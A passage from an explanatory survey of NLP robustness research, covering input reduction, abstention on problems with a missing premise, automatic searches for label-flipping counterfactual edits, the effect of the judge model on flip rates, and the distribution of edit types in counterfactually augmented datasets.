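| Up to 3 | 283 to 394 | 58% |
| Up to 4 | 351 to 468 | 47% |

Each check took about a minute, so checking the versions in the last row took roughly 35 hours. The counts don't show how often a deletion flips the label, because usable versions include both those that kept their label and those whose label was corrected. In a separate study, 20 participants judged that 12% of edited texts needed a new label and that 49% no longer made sense, but that sample mixed deletions with synonym swaps, negations and shuffled words.

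### Input reduction

A tester can also let the model determine which words to delete. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, wanted to know how much of an input a model needs to keep its answer. They defined the importance of a word as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

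Their method, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats this while the model's answer stays the same. They also explored several alternative deletions at each step to find the shortest possible remainder. They shortened only the hypothesis in SNLI and only the question in SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) and VQA (answering questions about an image).

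The reduction left an average of 1.5 words per hypothesis in SNLI and 2.3 words per question in each of the other tasks. The researchers then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The model's accuracy on these was 100% before and after the reduction, because the method never changes the model's answer.

| Task | People, full text | People, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
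| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |

People shown a reduced text next to one with randomly deleted words chose each about half the time. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its answer rose from 78% to 91%.

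In another example, the gold label changed at the first deletion. A passage describes where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practiced before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The method first deleted the word "Broncos", so the question could have been about either team. The model still gave the Broncos' practice ground with about the same confidence.

The SQuAD model had to pick some answer because it had no way to reply that a question was unanswerable, but this does less to justify its high confidence. The SNLI model had a suitable label available and still chose the wrong one. When the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", the model kept the label contradiction with 71% confidence, although the premise described a man and a woman dancing in the street.

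Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, since the models were never trained to be unsure about fragments. When they trained the models to be less certain about reduced texts, the average number of words left in a SQuAD question rose from 2.3 to 5.0, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can at least interpret. These results are dated, because the models were small and each was trained for a single task. Current chat models can reply that a question lacks information, and newer tests measure whether they do.

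### Math problems with a missing number

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. Let P be the set of facts in a problem, Q the question and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow from the facts. If P′ is P with one fact deleted, the problem has a missing premise when

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

In one grade-school problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 meters. Without the sprint length, the total could be any distance.

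The researchers took problems containing two or three numerical facts and deleted one at random from each. People then removed the problems that were still solvable, which left 582. For an easier test, the researchers paired the text of one problem with the question from another, so a story about cookies might end by asking how many pencils someone has. A model abstained if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The last two columns give the average length of the responses in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

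| Model | Abstained, number deleted | Abstained, wrong question | Length, complete problem | Length, number deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 96.3% | 212 | 202 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 99.0% | 156 | 103 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 99.0% | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 93.0% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5% | 84.3% | 1,226 | 3,246 |

These models abstained on at most 1.4% of the complete problems, so they weren't refusing at random. The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Their responses were two to four times as long when a number was missing, but only o1 abstained more often than the two non-reasoning models.

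The gap between the first two columns suggests that models recognize a mismatch much more easily than a single missing fact. Consistent with this, *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) reports that three small models, each given five irrelevant documents, recognized 94% to over 99% of questions as unanswerable. The models in Golsefid's tests also flagged nearly all the math problems that lacked essential information, but a language model had written those problems, and their gaps may have been more obvious than a single deleted number.

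### Reasoning training and abstention

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, for reasons such as a false premise or an unknown answer. They made three of the datasets from math and science benchmarks by deleting everything before the final question, a much larger cut than that of Fan and colleagues. The problem about James would be reduced to "How many total meters does he run a week?"

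Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average when two reasoning models were compared with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reduction also appeared in math and science, which such training targets. This is better evidence than a comparison of o3-mini with GPT-4o, which differ in many ways. But it comes from only two pairs of models, and the language model used to judge the responses matched human judgments only 88% of the time.

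Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in six pairs of open models. They also asked people to mark six questions each as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", and kept 83 participants after excluding inattentive ones. People identified the unanswerable questions better than chance, though less reliably than the answerable ones, and spent no longer on them. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did.

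The human task was easier in one respect, because people chose between two options after seeing examples of both, while the models had to write a full response. However, the models' prompt warned that information might be missing.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an incomplete problem may have missed the gap, or noticed it and answered anyway. Fan and colleagues found that in 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek R1's reasoning included doubts about whether the problem was solvable, usually by about the second step, but the model abstained in only 16.5%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

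Doubt in the reasoning doesn't always mean a model has noticed the missing information, because some models also doubt solvable problems. When Kirichenko and colleagues had their judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, more of the apparent abstentions were on answerable questions. This was most noticeable for s1, which often writes "Wait" and criticizes its own work.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, which counted a gap as noticed only if the reasoning explicitly recognized that information was missing or ambiguous. The table compares two open reasoning models in their original form, when prompted to check for missing information first, and after training to decide whether a question is answerable before solving it.

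| Model | Version | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | Training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| | Training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

In their original form, both models answered about 60% of the questions in which they had noticed a gap. The prompt alone roughly tripled abstention, so much of the failure came from the models treating every question as one they had to answer. After training, they almost always abstained when they noticed a gap. Qwen3 still overlooked 27% of the gaps, and a stronger tendency to abstain does not help with those.

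Both remedies reduce accuracy somewhat on complete questions, which a test containing only incomplete questions would not measure. Complete versions can also serve as a control in training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a model abstained more often after training on a payphone problem without its initial rate, but not after training on the same problem with the missing sentence included.

### Better responses than abstaining

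Someone who asks about James's sprints would probably find "nine times the length of a sprint" more useful than "I don't know". Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, therefore score responses on a scale:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Invents the missing information without saying so | 0 |
| States an assumption and answers | 25 |
| Abstains | 50 |
| Gives a formula with the unknown as a variable | 75 |
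| Asks for the missing information | 100 |

Three experts checked the benchmark's 274 problems. Some lack a number or a relation, and others have a condition that no longer fits. In one, a contestant answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29. The original problem awards 5 points for a correct answer and subtracts 2 for a wrong one, so she got seven right. In the edited version, correct answers still add points and wrong ones subtract them, but the amounts are missing. The example response gives a number based on invented point values.

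GPT-5 averaged 20, the same as a model that invents information 60% of the time and abstains the other 40%. Eight other models, two of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, scored between 4 and 12.

Some of the problems make these scores look worse than they should. One requires the ratio of black to white tiles without giving the number of tiles, but includes an instruction to answer with a number, which discourages replying with a formula or a question. Another defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n for numbers below 10, then requires the value of [11]. Extending the definition to 11 is a reasonable guess at what the writer meant, but it counts as an error in the benchmark.

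Scores can also be too high if a tester keeps the original answer key. *RealFin* (2026), which deletes conditions from finance questions, points out that a model can assume the usual value, reach the original answer and be marked correct.

### Facts the model can supply itself

A deletion makes a question unanswerable only if the model can't get the information elsewhere. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tried to ensure this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. For each example sentence j, the researchers calculated

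D(j) = number of questions that need a word found only in example j

and deleted the example with the highest score. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, one example contains the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), which two questions require. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was essential in this sense. In the other seven, any single example was redundant.

The researchers made a second version of each puzzle by deleting a random example, which brought the total to 106 edited puzzles. They told the models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" where the information was insufficient. GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, Gemini 3 Flash did so on two edited puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 21. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they weren't closely related to how much a deletion damaged the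 puzzle.

These low numbers don't prove that the models were making up answers. A model may have learned *hoti* in training, in which case its translation is correct even though it ignored the instruction. The formula also treats every word as a unit, so a model may recognize part of a missing word in another example. Given the answer key, Gemini judged that 13 of the 46 supposedly damaged puzzles in the targeted set were still solvable, and GPT-5.4 judged that 23 were. Both models could be wrong, and no human experts checked the puzzles.

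Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after an example it had labeled essential was deleted. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that Gemini may have memorized the published puzzle, but each model attempted each version only once, so the rise could also be due to chance. Newly written puzzles in invented languages would rule out both memorization and outside knowledge.

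## Automatic search for edits that flip a label

Input reduction deletes words for as long as the model's answer stays the same. A program can also search for the opposite, a small edit that changes the answer. Most such searches have four steps:

1. Choose which words to edit.
2. Propose replacements.
3. Run a model on the edited text and check whether its answer has changed.
4. Keep the smallest edit that worked, or try again.

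Polyjuice performs only the second step, without a target label. Experts wrote contrast sets without involving models, whereas here a model determines which edits to keep.

### Three early searches

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) aims to explain a classifier's answer by showing what changes to the text would lead to a different one. MiCE measures how strongly each word affects the classifier's score and hides the most influential words. T5, a language model, then fills the gaps. The researchers had trained T5 on texts with a label in front, so it fills the gaps to suit that label. For each new text, MiCE puts the desired label in front and tries hiding four different shares of the words, sampling 15 versions for each. It chooses the shares by binary search, hiding fewer words after a success and more after a failure, up to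 55% of the text. If nothing works, it edits the three best attempts further, for up to three rounds in all.

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, introduced CLOSS, which only swaps words. CLOSS gradually adjusts the numbers that represent each word in the classifier until they favor the other answer, with a penalty that keeps most words unchanged. A language model then converts the adjusted numbers into 30 candidate words for each position. Some swaps matter only in combination, so CLOSS estimates each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what a player adds to a team:

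value of a swap = average effect of sets of swaps with it − average effect of sets without it

CLOSS uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word swap changes the classifier's score. It then combines the swaps with the largest estimated effects until the label changes, replacing at most 15% of the words. It failed on 4% to 5% of texts. In film reviews averaging 57 words, it changed about 3% of the text, or roughly two words. When BERT classified these reviews, removing the Shapley values raised the failure rate from 4.1% to 11.6%.

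DISCO, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), had a different purpose. It produces training data for natural language inference, so its edits have to change the gold label. A parser splits the premise into phrases, and GPT-3 rewrites each phrase in turn to fit a new label. Simple rules then remove edits that copy too much of the hypothesis or flip the label just by adding a negation word. Finally, an inference classifier compares the probability of the new label before and after the edit:

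Δ = p(new label | edited pair) − p(new label | original pair)

DISCO keeps edits with a large Δ.

| Step | MiCE | CLOSS | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to edit | Most influential words | Most influential words | Each phrase of the premise in turn |
| Replacements | T5 fills the gaps | A language model proposes single words | GPT-3 fills the gap |
| Test | The classifier under study | The classifier under study | A separate inference classifier |
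| Keeping edits small | Searches for the smallest gaps that work | Changes at most 15% of words | Changes one phrase |

None of these methods guarantees the smallest possible edit. MiCE stops at its first success, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of the edit might have been enough to flip the label. Undoing the changes one at a time would show whether all of them were needed, but it would require running the classifier more times, and MiCE already took about 15 seconds per film review.

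Newer work applies the idea to tasks without a fixed set of labels. *CoCoGEC* (2026) looks for small changes to a sentence that make a grammar corrector miss errors it previously fixed.

### iFlip

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) describe iFlip in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*. Here a language model both chooses the words and replaces them. The first prompt contains the text, its current label and the target label, and asks for minimal changes. If the classifier gives the edited text the target label, the search stops. Otherwise the language model tries again, up to five times, with one of three kinds of feedback:

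- **Confidence:** the classifier's current answer and the probability it assigned to that answer.
- **Important words:** the words that most influenced the classifier, according to one of four standard methods, such as SHAP.
- **Written advice:** the language model's own analysis of its last attempt, with suggestions for the next one.

A further version combines all three.

The researchers used the language models OLMo 2-7B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B to write edits. The classifier was a version of BERT trained for each dataset. The datasets were IMDb film reviews, AG News (articles on world news, sports, business or technology) and SNLI, where the language model edited either the premise or the hypothesis.

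iFlip was compared with three other methods. FIZLE prompts the language model once for a minimal edit. CGG also uses one prompt, but adds examples and a list of the most important words. Causal What-Ifs has the language model criticize and revise its own edit for up to five rounds, without feedback from the classifier. It continues after a success in order to make the edit smaller.

### Flip rate, similarity and perplexity

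Write M for the classifier, x for an original text and x′ for its edited version. The *label flip rate* over N texts is

LFR = (number of texts with M(x′) ≠ M(x)) ÷ N

Despite the name, this formula counts prediction flips. It also counts a change to any other label, including one that isn't the target.

*Semantic similarity* measures how much of the original meaning remains. A separate model represents each text as a list of numbers e(x), and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

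SS = e(x) · e(x′) ÷ (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The researchers use this value to judge whether an edit is minimal, but it doesn't count changed words, so a close paraphrase with entirely new wording could still score high. MiCE measures the size of an edit more directly, as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original.

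*Perplexity* measures fluency. If GPT-2 assigns probability p(tᵢ) to the i-th of n tokens, given the tokens before it, then

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ))

A perplexity of 40 means that GPT-2's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a uniform choice among 40 tokens. Lower values mean the text is more predictable.

The table shows flip rates in percent, with similarity in brackets, for edits by Llama 3.3-70B.

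| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI premise | SNLI hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.7 (0.87) | 52.6 (0.69) | 30.7 (0.85) | 27.1 (0.94) |
| FIZLE | 92.4 (0.87) | 41.6 (0.71) | 40.2 (0.90) | 53.4 (0.93) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2 (0.79) | 63.6 (0.46) | 37.2 (0.82) | 42.0 (0.90) |
| iFlip, written advice | 99.6 (0.90) | 90.0 (0.53) | 56.6 (0.82) | 68.0 (0.86) |

iFlip had the highest flip rate on every dataset. Its edits to SNLI premises were less fluent than FIZLE's, with a perplexity of 69 compared with 42.

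The feedback itself seems to explain little of this advantage. The next table gives flip rates for OLMo 2-7B, including rates for versions of iFlip with no feedback and with randomly chosen "important" words.

| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI premise | SNLI hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| iFlip, no feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| iFlip, random words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
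| iFlip, important words (SHAP) | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| iFlip, written advice | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |

iFlip achieved most of its improvement over FIZLE without any feedback. Giving it random words as feedback worked about as well as giving it the important ones, and on SNLI premises random words beat every real kind of feedback. An obvious explanation for the improvement over FIZLE is that iFlip gets up to six attempts and stops as soon as one succeeds, though the prompts also differ. Stopping matters a great deal because further revision often undid a successful flip. When iFlip with confidence feedback had to continue through all its rounds, its flip rate on SNLI premises fell from 66% to 34%.

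### High flip rates from large edits

Suppose an imaginary classifier labels four five-word reviews as positive, and a search method changes one word in each.

| Original | Edited | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is really gripping | The plot is really **dull** | Negative |
| I loved the whole cast | I **hated** the whole cast | Negative |
| The ending was very moving | The ending was very **silly** | Negative |
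| A warm and clever comedy | A warm and **dumb** comedy | Positive |

A second method replaces each review with "Everyone involved should feel ashamed", which the classifier always labels negative.

| Measure | One-word edits | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% | 4 ÷ 4 = 100% |
| Words changed per successful edit | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | 5 ÷ 5 = 100% |

The second method has the higher flip rate, but its edits don't show which words the classifier responded to. A perplexity check wouldn't catch this, because the replacement above is a fluent sentence. A length limit wouldn't either, because the replacement has exactly as many words as the original. For example, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which edits suspected shortcuts such as gender markers, rejects rewrites with less than 0.75 or more than 1.30 times the original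 number of words.

Real searches show the same pattern in a milder form. On film reviews, MiCE flipped every answer by changing 17% of the words. Without T5's special training, it still flipped 99.5% of answers but changed 36% of the words, so the flip rate alone barely shows the effect of the training.

Some of iFlip's edits replace almost the whole text. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a man in a robe is making designs on dirt ground, and the hypothesis is that a man is making designs in the dirt outside. The edit that changed BERT's answer to contradiction was "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors." On AG News, the combined feedback reached a flip rate of 97.5% with Llama 3.3-70B, but the similarity was only 0.46. Changing an article's topic may require large edits, since a business story usually contains many business words.

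### Prediction flips without label flips

When the classifier makes a mistake, the search may accept an edit that doesn't change the gold label or reject one that does.

MiCE flipped a classifier's label for one film review from positive to negative by changing only the rating at the end, from "7/10" to "4/10". The rest of the review is overwhelmingly positive and praises the story and the acting. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that each changed at most 5% of a review. When the target label was "negative", the words that MiCE removed unusually often included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". The classifier had apparently learned to rely on ratings, a kind of annotation artifact.

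This is useful for finding bugs, but as a training example with the label "negative", the edited review would train a model to rely on the rating over the text. The researchers warn that using MiCE's edits as training data could reinforce such artifacts.

iFlip's search on one SNLI pair shows the second kind of error. The premise describes a girl pushing a scooter over grass, with trees in the background, and the hypothesis is "The girl is outside." BERT's answer was neutral, although entailment seems right, and the target was contradiction. The first edit put the girl "inside playing with a pink scooter", which does contradict the hypothesis. BERT still answered neutral, so the search continued. In the fourth round, the girl was "indoors riding a pink scooter", and BERT answered entailment. By the formula for the flip rate, that wrong answer counts as a success.

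Training results suggest that such errors matter for SNLI. Adding human-edited hypotheses to a classifier's training data raised its accuracy on SNLI from 40.9% to 58.4%. Adding iFlip edits by OLMo 2-7B instead gave an accuracy between 37.5% and 44.1%, depending on the feedback. On film reviews, where a single strong opinion word often determines the label, the iFlip edits helped nearly as much as human ones.

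DISCO's filter also relies on a classifier, but the researchers had people label a sample of its output. DISCO distinguishes a strict flip rate, which counts only edits that produce the target label, from a soft flip rate, which counts edits that produce any new label.

| Edits | Strict flip rate | Soft flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 83.1% | 93.3% |
| Written by crowd workers | 82.6% | 88.2% |

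The strict rates are practically equal. DISCO was weaker at turning entailment into contradiction, reaching the target in 78.5% of cases, compared with 86.4% for the crowd workers. Its soft rate there was 97.6%, so about a fifth of these edits made the pair neutral instead. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out that the crowd workers often created contradictions with simple negations.

### The choice of judge

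Researchers often replace human labels with those of a judge model, and the measured flip rate then depends on the judge. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested this by having RoBERTa judge edits they had made for BERT. On SNLI premises with Llama 3.3-70B, FIZLE's flip rate rose from 40.2% to 75.9% for the same edits, while iFlip's rose from 56.6% to 62.4%. With RoBERTa as the judge, FIZLE had the highest flip rate in five of six SNLI comparisons. iFlip had no clear advantage over FIZLE on SNLI even when it used RoBERTa during its search, so its lead on that dataset seems largely specific to BERT.

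In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues compared judges by their relationship to the model that wrote the edits. The judge could be the same model, a model from the same family, a version trained on a stronger model's output, or an unrelated model with or without special training on the dataset. The table shows flip rates for 45 edits per dataset, all written by Qwen2.5-14B with a version of FIZLE. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews.

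| Judge | Relationship to the writer | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same model | 57.8% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same family | 68.9% | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| BERT | Unrelated, trained on the dataset | 26.7% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 | Unrelated, not trained on the dataset | 71.1% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| People | – | 84.4% | 57.8% | 100.0% |

On AG News, the measured flip rate for the same edits ranged from 27% to 71%. Judges counted fewer flips than people did on AG News and SNLI but far more on SST-2, so correcting all judges upward or downward by a fixed amount wouldn't work.

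Across all comparisons, unrelated models without special training were closest to the human figure about twice as often as they were furthest from it. The reverse was true of unrelated models trained on the dataset, even though they were usually better at the ordinary task. On AG News, for example, BERT scored 95% and Phi-4 scored 80%. The trained models were plausibly further from the human figure because they respond to topic words left over from the original article, although the researchers suspect overlap between the training data and the test.

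The human figures are also an imperfect standard. The 100% for SNLI is hard to believe, since even the crowd workers' edits in DISCO's evaluation changed the label only 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants reacted too strongly to inserted words. The instructions also described the task as simulating a model's behavior, which may have led participants to look for the intended answer. If the true figure were nearer 88%, Phi-4's estimate in the table would be almost exactly right.

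Some edited texts have no clear label. To turn a sports story into a business story, Llama 3-70B wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and helped the Arizona Diamondbacks end a losing streak in the stock market. A judge still has to choose a topic for such a text. Letting judges mark a text as unclear, and reporting those cases separately, would make the flip rates easier to interpret.

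### Which edit types these searches find

Nobody appears to have sorted the results of these searches by edit type, as Wu and colleagues did with Polyjuice's training pairs. The existing analyses count words or parts of speech. Pope and Fern, for example, found that CLOSS changed adjectives more often when turning negative reviews positive than when turning positive reviews negative. When the classifier's task was to decide whether a passage answers a question, CLOSS often succeeded by changing a word that appeared in both.

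The design of a search rules out some perturbation types and favors others. CLOSS can't insert or delete words, and it sometimes turned opinion phrases into nonsense words, perhaps as a substitute for deleting them. DISCO's filter removes many negations. Prompts can also steer a language model toward one type. The sentiment prompt in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives GPT-4o one example, where "I love this movie" becomes "I dislike this movie". That example probably encourages one-word substitutions.

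Automatic searches also tend to edit different words than people do. On 76 film reviews from the expert-written contrast sets, MiCE changed 18% of the words and the experts changed 15%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words the experts changed. Some difference is expected because the experts were trying to change the gold label.

A more serious limitation is that the third step of the search, which keeps only edits that flip the prediction, discards every edit that should have changed the model's answer but didn't. If a classifier wrongly ignores changes from "two" to "three", the search may try such edits many times, but none will appear in its results. Someone who counts the successful edits might then conclude that numbers are unimportant to the task.

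The mix of edit types can also affect a study's conclusions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), two judge models predicted another model's answers to edited yes/no questions, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer. In four of six settings, explanations helped the weaker judge most after word substitutions. Quantifier changes, such as "all" to "some", were among the edits where explanations helped the stronger judge most. A study that used only one of these edit types could have reached a different conclusion about how useful the explanations were.

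Saving the rejected edits would be an easy improvement because the search has already generated them. People could then label a sample of accepted and rejected edits by type and gold label, which would show which types of edit the search finds and which ones the model misses.

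## Edit types left out of counterfactual datasets

When people write edits by hand, their habits affect which types of edits occur, much as the design of a search does. The effect is easiest to measure in *counterfactually augmented data*, which combines ordinary training examples with minimally edited copies that have a different gold label. Researchers built two such datasets in 2019 and 2020, one from SNLI and one from BoolQ, and used both for training and testing.

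### How crowd workers wrote the edits

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) uses 2,500 pairs from SNLI, split equally among the three labels. Crowd workers rewrote each hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the premise unchanged. In a separate task, workers rewrote each premise twice and left the hypothesis unchanged. The instructions were to avoid unnecessary changes.

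One premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" makes the pair an entailment, and "The man wears bifocals" makes it neutral. Three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers settled disagreements. The researchers kept an original pair only if all four of its edited versions were valid, which left 6,664 edits for training and 1,600 for testing.

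This design weakens the clues in the hypothesis, because the same hypothesis occurs with all three labels. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. It labeled 60.2% of unedited test pairs correctly after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 originals and edits.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) gave the BoolQ workers a simpler task in *More Bang for Your Buck*. Each worker saw a passage, a yes/no question and its answer, and changed the question to flip the answer. They could add or remove up to four terms. "Will there be a season 4 of Da Vinci's Demons?" has the answer no, and both "Was there a season 3?" and "Will there be no season 4?" have the answer yes. Workers kept trying until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer, although the model didn't have to get it wrong. Other workers then answered the new questions,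 and the researchers dropped any that people disagreed about or couldn't answer from the passage. The result was 17,323 questions in about 4,000 groups.

### Shares of each edit type

Joshi and He sorted the training portions of both datasets by edit type, using rules based on Polyjuice's list. They used six of the eight types, leaving out shuffles and restructurings.

| Edit type | Share of SNLI edits | Share of BoolQ edits |
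|---|---|---|
| Resemantic (replaces a phrase) | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| Lexical | 22.7% | 32.9% |
| Insertion | 21.2% | 10.2% |
| Deletion | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Quantifier | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Negation | 2.9% | 12.9% |

More than 60% of the edits in both SNLI and BoolQ replace a word or phrase. Few of the SNLI edits involve negation, and almost none of the BoolQ edits are deletions.

These shares cover only the edits that fit one of the six types. The SNLI counts total 6,896 examples, but Joshi and He count each edit together with its original, so there are about 3,400 edits, roughly half of those in the training data. The other half apparently fit none of the types, perhaps because many edits change several things at once.

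The tasks probably explain some of the differences. Adding "no" or "not" is a quick way to flip a yes/no question. Deleting words from a question rarely turns a yes into a no, and often leaves a question that the passage can't answer. The checks would have removed such questions. In SNLI, by contrast, deleting a detail from the premise is an easy way to make a pair neutral. One worker edited a premise about a girl who "has a tennis ball in her left pocket" to say only that she "has a tennis ball", so it no longer entailed that the ball was in her pocket.

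### Effects on a test score

The shares matter for testing because an overall score is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of an edit type × accuracy on that type)

Suppose a model gets 50% of negations right and 95% of every other type. On the SNLI mix, its score would be

0.029 × 50% + 0.971 × 95% = 93.7%

A model without this weakness would score 95%, so the failure on negation costs only 1.3 points. The same model would get a different score on each of these mixes:

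| Mix of edit types | Share of negations | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI edits | 2.9% | 93.7% |
| BoolQ edits | 12.9% | 89.2% |
| Six types in equal numbers | 16.7% | 87.5% |

Deletion in BoolQ is an even more extreme case. A model that got every deletion wrong would lose less than one point overall.

Scoring each edit type separately would reveal weaknesses on particular types, if each type had enough examples. Joshi and He's SNLI test set for negation contains only 80 examples, including the unedited ones. At that size, a measured accuracy of 50% could easily be off by ten points. If a dataset has no examples of a type, a high overall score isn't evidence that a model handles that type well.

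### How edits can make useful features look irrelevant

Missing edit types can also affect what a model learns. Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. A worker changes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something", which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Only the verb differs, so "two" occurs once with each label, and a simple model trained on these two examples would give it no weight. The model would miss the contradiction if someone changed "two" to "three" in the original hypothesis.

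Joshi and He also express the argument as a linear model. They distinguish *robust features*, whose relation to the label is the same in all data, from *spurious features*, such as annotation artifacts, whose relation to the label can change in new data. In the table, a worker edits one robust feature and leaves the rest of the example unchanged.

| Example | Edited robust feature | Unedited robust feature | Spurious feature | Label |
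|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

All three features match the label before the edit, but only the edited feature matches it across both examples. The spurious feature is meant to stop matching the label, but the unedited robust feature stops matching it too.

In the full model, each feature also has random noise, and the weights come from ordinary least-squares regression:

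w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

Here x is the list of features and y is the label, +1 or −1. Edits that change every robust feature reduce the weights of the spurious features to zero and leave the robust weights at their correct values. Edits that change only some of the robust features also reduce the weights of the unchanged robust features to zero.

Whether partial edits are better than none depends on how much of the useful information they cover. Let a be the squared norm of the edited features' average values, on a scale where all robust features together have a squared norm of 1. Joshi and He give the spurious features the same total strength. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and that of an ideal model that uses only robust features. The test data have no link between the spurious features and the label. The errors are then:

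- without edits: 1/6
- with partial edits: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

The two are equal at a = 0.5, so in this model partial edits do harm if they cover less than half of the robust signal.

Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.767, because their proof omits the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features in the test data. These features are correlated because both depend on the label, and including their covariance gives the second formula above. At an intermediate value such as a = 0.6, the paper's threshold implies that edits do harm, but the error is 0.125 with edits and 0.167 without them.

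The threshold also depends on the test data. If the spurious features pointed to the wrong label instead of being unrelated to it, the error without edits would rise to 7/18, and partial edits would be worth making when a is above 1/8. A table of edit types is not enough to determine a, because 2.9% of the edits could cover much more or much less than 2.9% of the useful information. Only experiments can show whether edits cause harm in the way the model describes.

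### Training on one type and testing on the others

Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edited versions of them, with each training set using one type of edit. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with training sets as columns and test sets as rows.

| Tested on | Unedited data | Lexical edits | Insertions | Resemantic edits |
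|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertion | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Resemantic | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
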